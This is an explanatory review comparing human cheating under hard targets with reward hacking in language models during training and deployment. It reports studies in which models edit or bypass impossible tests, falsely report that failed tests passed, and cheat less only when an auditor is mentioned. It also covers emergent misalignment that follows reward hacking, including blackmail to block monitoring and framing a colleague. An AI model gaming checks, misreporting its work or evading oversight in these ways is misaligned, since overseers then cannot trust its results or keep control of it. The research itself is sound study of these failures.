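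In one test, the model had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. The "desperate" pattern was weak during its first attempt, grew stronger after each failure, and peaked when the model considered cheating. The model then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a fast program that worked only for lists with that property. The pattern faded after the program passed.

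To test whether the "desperate" pattern contributed to cheating or was only a by-product of failing, Anthropic steered the model on a range of similar tasks. Adding the pattern increased cheating, and adding the "calm" pattern reduced it. With the "desperate" pattern added, the model's written reasoning sometimes remained composed and methodical, so a reader might notice nothing unusual. The researchers stress that these patterns don't show that a model feels anything.

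Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues explicitly compared models with people, citing the 2004 word-puzzle experiment. They looked for a broader pattern, which they call task badness, by comparing stories about everyday tasks going badly with stories about tasks going well. The tasks ranged from tuning a piano to repairing software, and none involved cheating. The stories were not allowed to name emotions or state how the task was going.

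To check the pattern, researchers showed models a message saying that a fix had failed the tests for the Nth time and the test run had taken M seconds. The pattern grew stronger as the number of failures rose, up to about ten, but barely changed with the number of seconds.

They then gave Qwen3.6-27B an impossible task from *ImpossibleBench*. In runs where the model edited a test, the pattern grew by more than half over the ten turns before the edit, while it barely changed in runs without cheating. After the model cheated, the pattern fell almost to its level in runs on a solvable version of the task. The researchers describe this as relief, though the drop may simply reflect that the tests now passed.

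In 73% of the honest runs, the pattern at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated, so no level made cheating inevitable.

### What happens when researchers remove the pattern

On one impossible task, Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of runs. The researchers subtracted various patterns from its activity, always by the same amount:

| Pattern subtracted | Cheating rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 97% |
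| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task is going badly | 39% |
| Emotional part of "going badly" alone | 33% |
| Remaining part of "going badly" alone | 70% |

Removing nostalgia reduced the cheating rate by 14 points, although nostalgia should have nothing to do with cheating. Interfering with the model probably doesn't explain the drop on its own, because subtracting a random pattern left the rate unchanged. Desperation and task badness had much larger effects than nostalgia.

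With task badness reduced by this amount, the model still pointed out that the tests were impossible, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. Its behaviour changed although its knowledge did not, which is hard to explain if the pattern is only an estimate of the chance of honest success. This is the best evidence that something resembling pressure affects whether models cheat.

Doubling the reduction eliminated cheating, but for a worse reason. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that a test had passed immediately after being shown that the test had failed.

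The results were weaker in two other models. In Gemma 4, subtracting the pattern reduced cheating on *ImpossibleBench* from 42% to 20% at the strongest setting, but had no effect on *CheatBench*. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting it reduced cheating on programming problems from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it didn't increase cheating. The pattern was just as strong in runs that ended in honest failure as in runs with cheating.

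These findings are compatible with the weak effect of threats. A threat in a prompt comes before the model has failed at anything, whereas both research teams saw the patterns grow as failures accumulated. Roth and colleagues didn't measure whether their threats strengthened any such pattern. The steering was also much stronger than any natural change, about ten times the rise that preceded cheating in Qwen. Steering the pattern can change how often a model cheats, but natural changes in the pattern probably explain only part of the cheating.

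Another result suggests that repeated failure increases cheating only moderately. Zhong and colleagues found an average cheating rate of 33% when models had one submission, and 38% when models could submit several times and were told which tests had failed. However, models with one submission could run the tests themselves beforehand, so some of them had probably already failed several times.

### Letting a model say that a task cannot be done

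An Atlanta principal who reported a missed target risked losing the job, and Army officers had no acceptable way to report that they hadn't done the training. A model that has to keep submitting code until the tests pass is in a similar position. Zhong and colleagues let a model that found an error in the task end the run by submitting a phrase that asked for human help.

On software projects with contradictory tests, letting models ask for help reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. It also slightly reduced success on ordinary tasks, presumably because models sometimes asked for help when they could have continued.

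A gentler version had a smaller effect. In a forum experiment described in *AI emotions and aligned behavior*, the experimenter used a note to warn the model that some tests might be impossible, ask it not to cheat, and tell it to write the most correct solution it could and explain its reasoning. Cheating fell from 83% to 67% (p = 0.02). The experimenter intended the note to relieve desperation, but the drop could also have come from the request not to cheat or the warning that the tests might be wrong.

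Both experiments changed only the instructions. Rewarding a model during training for admitting failure is harder to get right. Suppose a pass earns 1 point and a shortcut passes 90% of the time. On an impossible task, giving up scores higher on average than the shortcut only if it earns more than 0.9 points. But if trainers award 0.95 points for giving up on any task, the model also scores higher by abandoning every task it would solve less than 95% of the time.

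Trainers can avoid this by including tasks they know to be impossible and rewarding the model for giving up only on those. If giving up on such a task earns 1 point, it beats the shortcut's average of 0.9. But the model must identify which tasks are impossible. If it estimates a 50% chance that a task is impossible, giving up earns 0.5 on average, while the shortcut still earns 0.9. Catching two-thirds of shortcuts would reduce the shortcut's average to 0.3 and make giving up the better choice. Rewarding the model for giving up therefore works best with a grader that is good at catching shortcuts.

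A model can identify a task as impossible and still not report it. Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model than those Zhong and colleagues tested, consistently identified that the tests contradicted each other. Without steering, it usually concluded that one test contained a typo and edited it, despite being told not to.

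## What happens after cheating pays: people and models

When cheating is rewarded, it can grow, as when a student who once claimed one extra word starts claiming three, or it can spread to other activities. In Atlanta, each false score raised the next target, so the cheating had to grow. Experiments suggest that people's lies sometimes grow even without rising targets, though the evidence is mixed. With models, the bigger worry is that cheating will spread, because some models that learned to cheat on tests later deceived people in situations unrelated to tests.

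### Small lies that grow

In a 2016 experiment by Garrett and colleagues, people looked at pictures of jars partly filled with pennies and estimated how much money the jars held. The payment rules gave them a reason to guess too high or too low, and depending on the condition, a wrong guess helped or harmed either themselves or a partner. According to *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, a review of research on a brain region involved in emotion, the lies that helped the liar grew over the rounds.

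Brain scans showed that the amygdala responded less as people kept lying for their own benefit, and a drop in its response predicted that the next lie would be bigger. Perhaps lying feels less bad with repetition, as it seemed to for Army officers who signed dozens of false forms. But while Anthropic altered the "desperate" pattern in its model, the brain researchers only measured the amygdala's activity, so the drop may have accompanied the growing lies without causing them.

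Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The Slippery Slope*, attribute the growth in cheating to moral disengagement. Ordóñez told UNC's Kenan-Flagler Business School that people excuse a small lapse and then feel fine about doing something slightly worse. In one experiment, the team prevented cheating by having participants think about risks and bad outcomes just before they had a chance to cheat, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*.

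Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, reports four experiments in which people tended to go straight to serious corruption, which contradicts the idea of a gradual slide. This may be because people need only one excuse for a single large act but a new one for each small act in a series. Both findings could be true, since small lies might grow among people who have started lying even if most serious corruption begins suddenly.

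### Does one kind of cheating cause another?

If the same people cheat on their expenses and their taxes, the first habit may have led to the second, or they may be less honest than others. Brain scans by Speer and colleagues fit the second explanation. According to the commentary *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, people who frequently cheated showed more activity in regions linked to self-control when they chose to be honest. This suggests that some people are honest by default and others have to make an effort to be. That difference could lead the same people to cheat in many settings without one act of cheating causing another.

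To find out whether cheating spreads from one task to another, researchers would have to reward a random half of their participants for cheating on the first task, then compare how much the two halves cheat on the second. Welsh's 2014 study of cheating in unrelated areas came fairly close, but it tested the effect of a hard goal, not of earlier cheating.

### Models that learned to cheat on code

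With models, researchers can run this experiment by training copies of the same model with and without a working shortcut. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known study of this kind, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about several shortcuts, either by describing them in its instructions or by training it on invented articles about them. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that came from Anthropic's real training and that the shortcuts worked on. One shortcut made the program exit before any test could run.

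After the model learned to cheat, its behaviour changed elsewhere too. According to the summary of the results in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), it reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) found something similar without reinforcement learning, by training models to imitate many examples of low-stakes cheating. The models then cheated in new settings and in some cases did unrelated harm, according to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026). Cheating can therefore spread from trivial examples, even if no grader has rewarded the model for cheating.

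Jose and Stastny reproduced the Anthropic result with Llama-3.3-70B, a model anyone can download. They used 103 coding problems, modelled on *ImpossibleBench*, with deliberately incorrect tests, and described the available shortcuts in the instructions. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, nearly every answer used a shortcut by the end of training.

The researchers then gave the models unrelated scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, it could invent evidence that a colleague had broken financial rules, which would lead the firm to give AI a larger role in trading. The researchers combined these results with eight ratings from simulated conversations into a score from 0 to 1. The five runs in which the model learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Misconduct rose as these models learned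 to cheat, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned to.

### A less consistent result

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try, then trained the models with DAPO. They did not train on an easier set for comparison, so they can't say whether hard problems made the misconduct more likely to spread.

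When the instructions described the shortcuts, all four models learned to cheat in most runs, even though the same instructions told them not to. When the models knew about the shortcuts only from invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not. The table shows how often the Olmo models then misbehaved:

| Model and run | Average over six tests | Tried to disrupt monitoring | Framed a colleague |
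| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the misconduct came from the colleague scenario, so the models were far from misbehaving everywhere. Reading about the shortcuts also made Olmo 32B misbehave more before it had any reinforcement learning, though it still misbehaved significantly more than a version trained with the shortcuts disabled. The difference was less clear for Olmo 7B, because the comparison version had also become slightly worse.

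GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat when a configuration mistake put both the documents and the descriptions in its instructions, but its average rate of misconduct fell. The team also used a stricter judge than Anthropic's, because the original tests had sometimes counted gibberish or confusion as misconduct. The stricter judge may explain part of the difference between the two studies, along with the choice of models and training tasks.

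### Telling a model that the shortcut is allowed

Telling a model during training that it is allowed to cheat, a technique known as inoculation prompting, can prevent cheating from spreading to other misconduct. In some of their runs, Jose and Stastny added a note saying that the model's only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this setting. These models still learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that giving permission was the most reliable remedy they tried.

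A similar instruction during training can reduce cheating once trainers remove it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to imitate programs that returned the one answer a visible test required and failed on other inputs. When the training prompts explicitly asked for such programs, the model cheated less on ordinary requests afterwards. With two of the four wordings, it wrote correct programs more often than before training, even though every training example was a cheat.

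The wording of the training instruction matters a great deal. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model to praise users whose mathematical answers were always right, which also taught it to agree with users who were wrong. Telling the model during training to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct reduced this effect much more than telling it to "respond" as if the answer was correct.

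Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from permission, but they did only one training run for each of six wordings. The technique may also hide misconduct without removing it. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code while instructing them to be malicious. The models behaved well under ordinary instructions, but telling them they were evil easily brought the misconduct back, and telling them they wrote secure code did so to some degree.

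Riché and Warncke offer a partial explanation in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. A model may carry over less of what it has learned, good or bad, whenever later prompts differ from those in training. Part of the benefit could therefore come from changing the prompt, regardless of its content. This probably doesn't explain the whole benefit, because Wichers and colleagues also tried unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, and these worked much worse.

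### Permission and self-image

People also seem to treat an act differently when it is permitted. A student has no reason to feel like a cheat after inventing words at an experimenter's request. The review *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information* reports that people judge justified lies less harshly and may even experience them differently. By analogy, a model that breaks its instructions to pass a test might learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules, while a model with permission learns only to do as it is told.

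The same technique also works where self-image can hardly matter. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on restaurant reviews chosen so that every review mentioning the ambience had a high rating. The model learned to expect high ratings whenever a review mentioned ambience. Instructing the model during training to rate such reviews higher prevented much of this mistake later. A simpler explanation that fits both cases is that when the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training does less to change how the model behaves without the instruction.

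Jose and Stastny also tested whether a model could hold the permission as a belief. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find and fix flaws. The model then defended reward hacking even when challenged, and judged its own cheating more favourably. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, worse than the models not trained on the documents. The documents should have reduced its misconduct if its opinion of cheating were what mattered. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and bad behaviour.

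The human evidence also complicates the analogy. In Welsh and Ordóñez's account of the slippery slope, feeling that a lapse was acceptable leads people to commit a larger one. People's own excuses may work differently from permission given by someone in charge, but no experiment described here compares the two in both people and models. The similarity between people and models is a reason to run such experiments, but it doesn't show a shared mechanism.

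### Why traits spread together

Training can make a trait more common without rewarding it, if the trait tends to appear in answers that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that is visible in the model's answers, the equation is

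ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, T is the average of s over all the model's answers, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. The trait becomes more common if training makes the answers that show it more likely.

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 10% of its attempts at an impossible task. Half of the shortcuts and 10% of the honest attempts include reasoning that dismisses the user's wishes, so this reasoning appears in 14% of all attempts. Training then raises the share of shortcuts to 40%. If nothing else changes, the dismissive reasoning rises to 26% of attempts, although the grader did not evaluate it.

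Now suppose permission makes the dismissive reasoning unnecessary, so that it appears in only 10% of the shortcuts too. Its overall share then stays at 10%, however common the shortcuts become. This may be how permission stops misconduct from spreading, and it requires no assumption about guilt or self-image.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The equation closely matched this change.

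However, the researchers worked out ω by comparing the model's probabilities before and after each training step, so the equation accounts for a change that has already happened. By itself, it can't predict why training on code would alter how a model treats a colleague.

### What varied training is predicted to favour

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means working out what will score well and doing that.

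Suppose training reinforces 1,000 successful attempts. A trick that works on only one kind of task can be reinforced at most 100 times if the attempts are spread evenly over 10 kinds, and at most twice if they are spread evenly over 500. Working out what the grader rewards may help with every kind of task, so it can be reinforced up to 1,000 times in both cases. In the mathematical model described in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the tasks lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start.

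A model can seek reward without reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that notices it could fake a test result but decides against it because a grader would probably catch it. That model behaves as intended, but for the wrong reason. Varied training might therefore produce models that cheat less where checking is good but more where it is poor, and the extra cheating would be hard to notice in a well-checked test.

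The evidence on whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reward-seeking increased during training in one of OpenAI's models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this increase with Olmo 3 and did not find it. The two models differed in many ways, so comparing them doesn't test the prediction about task variety. A direct test would give copies of one model the same amount of training on either a few kinds of task or many, and compare how often each copy reasons about its grader.

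## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

A cheating teacher is more like a model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards than one that finds a shortcut by accident. So how well the comparison with people holds depends on which features of cheating we compare and how training has already changed the model.

### Earlier uses of the comparison

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI system's reward with an employment contract. No contract can specify what a worker should do in every situation, because its writers can't foresee everything and a court can't check everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards have similar gaps for similar reasons, so badly specified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

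The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than paying them by test scores, because paying by scores draws effort away from things that tests don't measure well, such as creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the same argument to AI systems with several goals, only some of which are easy to reward.

They also point out that someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could lead to a fine, a bad reputation or guilt. But a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase.

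This account fits teachers who spend the year on test practice, which uses a gap in the contract, better than it fits teachers who change pupils' answers, which breaks an explicit rule. Guilt and reputation also failed to prevent the cheating in Atlanta. Unlike the robot, today's language models have learned about human rules from their training text, so they often identify a shortcut as cheating.

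In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) come closer to comparing teachers with AI training. They discuss altered test scores in Georgia and other states, the false accounts at Wells Fargo, and attempts to manipulate YouTube's recommendations. They attribute all of these to giving a metric too much importance, and argue that AI increases the danger because training a model means optimising a metric. However, they mention reward hacking only as a related problem, and concentrate on systems that involve both people and algorithms. Their argument also applies equally to easy and hard targets.

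They add that honest teachers can suffer when others cheat. If pupils arrive with inflated scores, their next teacher may seem to have failed when the scores return to normal. Something similar happens in GRPO, where shortcuts that pass raise the group's average, so training penalizes failed honest attempts more heavily.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tests theories of crime on AI models. One is the sociologist Robert Merton's 1938 argument that people may turn to illegitimate means when they can't reach a socially valued goal legitimately. Ozer and Nti gave seven models 20 short programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. They counted a model as cheating if it edited the test file or wrote code that passed the faulty test. They used the theories to predict behaviour and did not claim that models feel anything.

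### Comparing feature by feature

| Feature of human cheating | Does it carry over to AI training? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating gains people more when honest effort falls short | Yes | A pass earns the same reward however the model achieved it, so a shortcut gains most where honest attempts usually fail. |
| Cheating depends on the distance from the target | Partly | Models cheat more in harder games, much as weak Chicago classrooms cheated more under probation. But a pass-or-fail grader gives a shortcut the same reward whether honest work nearly passed or was hopeless, so it creates no near-miss effect. |
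| False results raise the next target | Partly | Some trainers bring in harder tasks as the pass rate rises, and shortcuts raise it too. But they also drop the tasks that the model now passes. |
| Pass marks attract cheating | Yes | In both cases, the reward jumps at a particular result. |
| Fear and shame lead people to cheat | Unknown | Patterns linked to failure affect cheating in some finished models, but the evidence doesn't cover training. |
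| Self-image limits how much people cheat | Mostly not | A model may start out reluctant to cheat, but the grader doesn't give a blatant shortcut less reward than a subtle one. |
| Individuals differ | Yes, between models | Some models never cheat on tasks where others always do. But copies of one model share its tendencies, unlike the teachers in a school. |
| People cheat less when someone is watching | Partly | A warning about an auditor affects only some models. In training, monitoring matters if it changes the score. |

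Prasad and colleagues provide more evidence on the gain from cheating. Their agents cheated less when they had more data. The researchers think this is because more data makes the honest solution easier to find. This matches the earlier finding that models hacked less when they trained on easier problems.

Targets that rise with past performance give people a reason to hold back that models usually lack. Thomas and Uminsky quote a saying from the Soviet Union that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105% but never by 125%. A director who produced 125% would face a much higher target the next year. Wells Fargo bankers did something similar when they saved accounts in December to count them in January. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for an attempt doesn't depend on how hard the next tasks are, so training doesn't reward a model for holding back.

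The evidence on whether fear increases cheating varies with the kind of pressure. In the original part of Ozer and Nti's study, three of the five models cheated, doing so in 68% of runs without pressure, 86% with a history of repeated failure and criticism, and 67% with a threat of shutdown. This agrees with the earlier findings that threats made little difference while the patterns linked to cheating grew as failures accumulated. But the researchers separated the two kinds of pressure only after seeing the results. Their planned test combined them and found no significant effect after correction for multiple testing (p = 0.093).

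Differences between models were much larger than the effect of pressure. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs, while Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its runs. These differences don't necessarily reflect a company's general approach, since an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, had the highest cheating rate of seven agents on Prasad and colleagues' data tasks, at 76.1%.

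Asking a model about its behaviour doesn't reliably show how it will act. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas about work, but it cheated on 86% of the programming runs.

Ozer and Nti also tested what happens when a model expects someone to check its work. In half the runs, a notice stated that a human auditor would review every change to the files:

| Model | Cheating without the notice | Cheating with the notice |
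| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek and Qwen did not cheat less when the notice was present, but when they did cheat, their reasoning mentioned the risk of detection much more often. In one run, Qwen edited the test and reasoned that an auditor would understand why the fix was necessary.

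The observers in Atlanta's schools were a much stronger check than a sentence in a prompt, because they were in the building. The closest equivalent in training is a monitor that lowers the score when it detects a shortcut. However, penalising detected cheating can also teach a model to hide its cheating.

### Choosing to cheat and learning to cheat

A teacher who changes a pupil's answer knows the rule and decides to break it, expecting a higher score. Reinforcement learning can produce a shortcut without any of this. In the word problem about Henry's pills, a model that failed to multiply by 14 would give the same answer as the faulty answer key. Training would reinforce the mistake even though the model had not tried to cheat.

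However, many finished models do recognise the problem. Ozer and Nti had two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, assess the reasoning in all 467 runs with cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in some of these runs, so it also judged its own reasoning, but without seeing the models' names. In 97% of the runs, both judges agreed that the model had recognised the conflict between the test and the specification. In 34%, the model had called its approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating.

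Recognising that two instructions conflict does not settle which one takes priority. The researchers first told models to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. In a later set of 280 runs, they added that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome, and none of the seven models cheated. Some of the original cheating therefore came from an ambiguity that Atlanta's teachers did not face, since nobody had suggested they might be allowed to change answers.

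The difference between choice and training would also shrink if training taught models to aim for reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it generally doesn't. On this view, a reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led to it, and these need not be about the reward. If a person presses a button to reward an AI system each time it puts trash in a can, training strengthens the system's habits of dealing with trash. The system may later work out that the button delivers the reward, but it has no reason to press the button itself, because training has not strengthened any habit of seeking the reward.

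Training keeps whatever scores well, but Turner argues that this need not produce models that want high scores, because selecting for reward selects equally for everything that always comes with it. If a system is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and that goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, but it did not make this the aim of everything they do.

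Impossible tasks partly weaken this reply. When a programming task has accurate tests, a model passes them by following the instructions, so training doesn't favour one aim over the other. When only a shortcut can pass the tests, the model can't do both, and training favours passing the tests. But this still doesn't show that the model wants the reward, because passing the tests earns the reward on both kinds of task.

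Turner also accepted that training on many kinds of task might strengthen reward-focused thinking, which is close to the later argument about varied training. The essay did not analyse systems that learn language before reinforcement learning. Language models have already learned about rewards and graders from text when reinforcement learning begins, so it may strengthen reward-focused thoughts that the models can already produce.

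### Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader

The Apollo Research and OpenAI study that found reward-seeking increasing during training partly tests Turner's argument. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers measured it by changing those beliefs.

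Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader preferred one harmless coding style, such as double quotation marks, and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy tends to write in the style its grader supposedly prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'. The two groups need opposite preferences because a model might otherwise adopt the grader's style on the assumption that users like it too.

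The researchers did this with four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. When the documents set any two of those three against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training, so later versions had not just become more responsive to invented documents in general.

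In another test, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. In one set of documents, the grader favored finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly wanted honesty |
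| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise in nearly 87% of runs before it saw any documents. The large gap therefore appeared mainly because it became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

This result doesn't refute Turner's claim, which sets a stricter test. A reward optimiser in Turner's sense would rather get the reward without finishing the task than finish the task without the reward. A model that breaks a promise to finish its work may be pursuing the task, the reward or both. But the result does show a model adjusting its behaviour to what it expects to score well, as a teacher does when changing students' answers. Training that only reinforces past successes can apparently produce a model that anticipates rewards.

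Rewarding shortcuts may strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where they learned to edit the tests. On short Python tasks, the shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists averaged 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents did not mention the shortcuts these models had learned.

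The increase in o3 comes from a single training run, and the tests used mostly short, simple programming tasks. The attempt to find the same increase in Olmo 3 failed. Højmark and colleagues also needed many adjustments to make their method reliable, so if it detects no reward-seeking in a new model, the model may not seek reward or the method may not have worked.

Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Awareness of a grader is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour, but it suggests that graders matter for models other than o3.

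### What happens to a target nobody can meet

People given an impossible target usually have to keep working under it. Atlanta's principals had three years to meet their targets, and Army companies were required year after year to do more training than they could complete. Each failure could lead to criticism or the loss of a job, even for people who never cheated.

A task that a model always fails teaches it nothing, and a difficulty filter removes such tasks anyway. An impossible task therefore does not push an honest model towards cheating until the model finds a shortcut that sometimes passes.

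Atlanta's district did roughly the opposite, replacing the principals who missed their targets and keeping the targets.

The difference is smaller within a single long task. An agent may fail the same tests many times before its attempt ends, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that the "going badly" pattern grows as those failures accumulate. After 23 failures on a difficult programming problem, the small model GPT-OSS-20B reasoned that it couldn't produce a solution and might cheat by calling a forbidden function that returned the expected answer. The problem had a legitimate solution that the model hadn't found.

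The protection also ends when training does. Users don't filter their requests by difficulty, so a finished model may spend hours on something that can't be done, which puts it in a position closer to that of an Army officer.

### How common the cheating becomes

Most people in the experiments stayed honest even when they could have gained by cheating. In the word puzzle, 70% of students with the paid goal never overstated their results. Outside the laboratory, Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in only about one in twenty Chicago classrooms each year.

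Reinforcement learning can lead a model to use a rewarded shortcut almost every time. In the experiment with incorrect tests, the models that learned to cheat were using a shortcut in nearly every answer by the end of training.

Suppose 30 of 100 students cheat and all of them get paid. The payment doesn't make the other 70 cheat in the next round. Suppose instead that a model takes a shortcut in 30% of its attempts, and that the shortcut passes 90% of the time while honest attempts pass 20% of the time. If the model then learns to imitate only the attempts that passed, it will take the shortcut in about 66% of its attempts after one round, 90% after two and 98% after three. Real training methods change models more gradually, but each success still changes the model that makes every later attempt.

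Organisations can partly copy this process by promoting people who report good results and dismissing those who don't. The Army may come close, since false training reports seemed routine there. People also learn from each other, as when the principal of Parks told staff that other schools were cheating. But changing a workforce this way takes years and leaves many people unchanged.

Training can make honesty uniform too, if the grader rewards it and catches shortcuts. Two Claude models never cheated in Ozer and Nti's study, so a finished model can be consistently honest on such tasks, though the study can't show which part of their training was responsible.

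### Does the arithmetic make the human evidence redundant?

When the chances of passing by a shortcut and by honest work are known for a training run, one can predict reward hacking without knowing anything about schools or banks. The shortcut's gain is the difference between those chances, and evidence that teachers cheat adds nothing to that calculation.

But the calculation also requires knowing how often the model tries the shortcut at the start. A model that takes the shortcut once in 100 attempts is initially pushed towards it about 100 times as strongly as one that takes it once in 10,000. The starting rate depends partly on what the model learned from human writing, so how people behave under hard targets, and how they write about it, could affect the result.

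Ozer and Nti found that models reproduce human excuses as well as human shortcuts. When models chose a shortcut in the hypothetical dilemmas, their answers contained an average of 3.23 kinds of excuse that criminologists have recorded among offenders, such as denying responsibility or claiming necessity. Honest answers contained an average of 0.02. However, the researchers had told the models to assume human impulses in these dilemmas, so the excuses may partly reflect role-play.

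The arithmetic also doesn't predict how a finished model will respond after its tenth failure, when no reward is involved. Research on people provided useful hypotheses here. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues drew partly on the 2004 word-puzzle experiment for the idea that cheating follows from a task going badly, and then tested it on models.

Human cases can also help trainers detect cheating. A trainer often doesn't know how many passes came from shortcuts, just as Chicago's officials didn't know how many scores were real. The city's retest, which was guarded against cheating, resembles running a model's program on hidden tests. Both check a reported success against a new result that the same shortcut is unlikely to improve.

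### The payoff explanation

The payoff explanation is well supported for AI training. It follows from how common training methods use scores, and it fits the experiments with easier problems and harder loopholes. The claim about difficulty filters is its weakest part, because no experiment described here compares shortcuts with and without a filter.

The same explanation only partly works for people. It fits the extra cheating under target pay and in Chicago's weak classrooms. But money alone can't explain why most students in the word puzzle turned down an easy $14, or why those who lied mostly did so when they were one word short. Counting guilt as a penalty and kindness to pupils as a reward can make the theory fit, but much of the explanation then comes from psychology.

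### The psychological explanation

For people, there is good evidence that feelings and self-image affect cheating, although fear of dismissal is hard to separate from the cost of losing a job. For finished models, the evidence is mixed but substantial. Steering experiments with Qwen both raised and lowered its rate of cheating. On a task where the model normally cheated in 41% of runs, adding the "going badly" pattern raised the rate to 87%, and the model gave up on honest fixes sooner. Adding the pattern also raised cheating in Gemma 4, from 42% to 56%, but not in GPT-OSS-20B.

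The patterns don't always do what the corresponding feelings seem to do in people. In the simple model of the word puzzle, guilt discourages cheating. In Qwen, patterns for guilt, remorse and shame grew stronger before the model edited a test. The increase might reflect the planned cheating or just the repeated failures, and the measurements can't show which.

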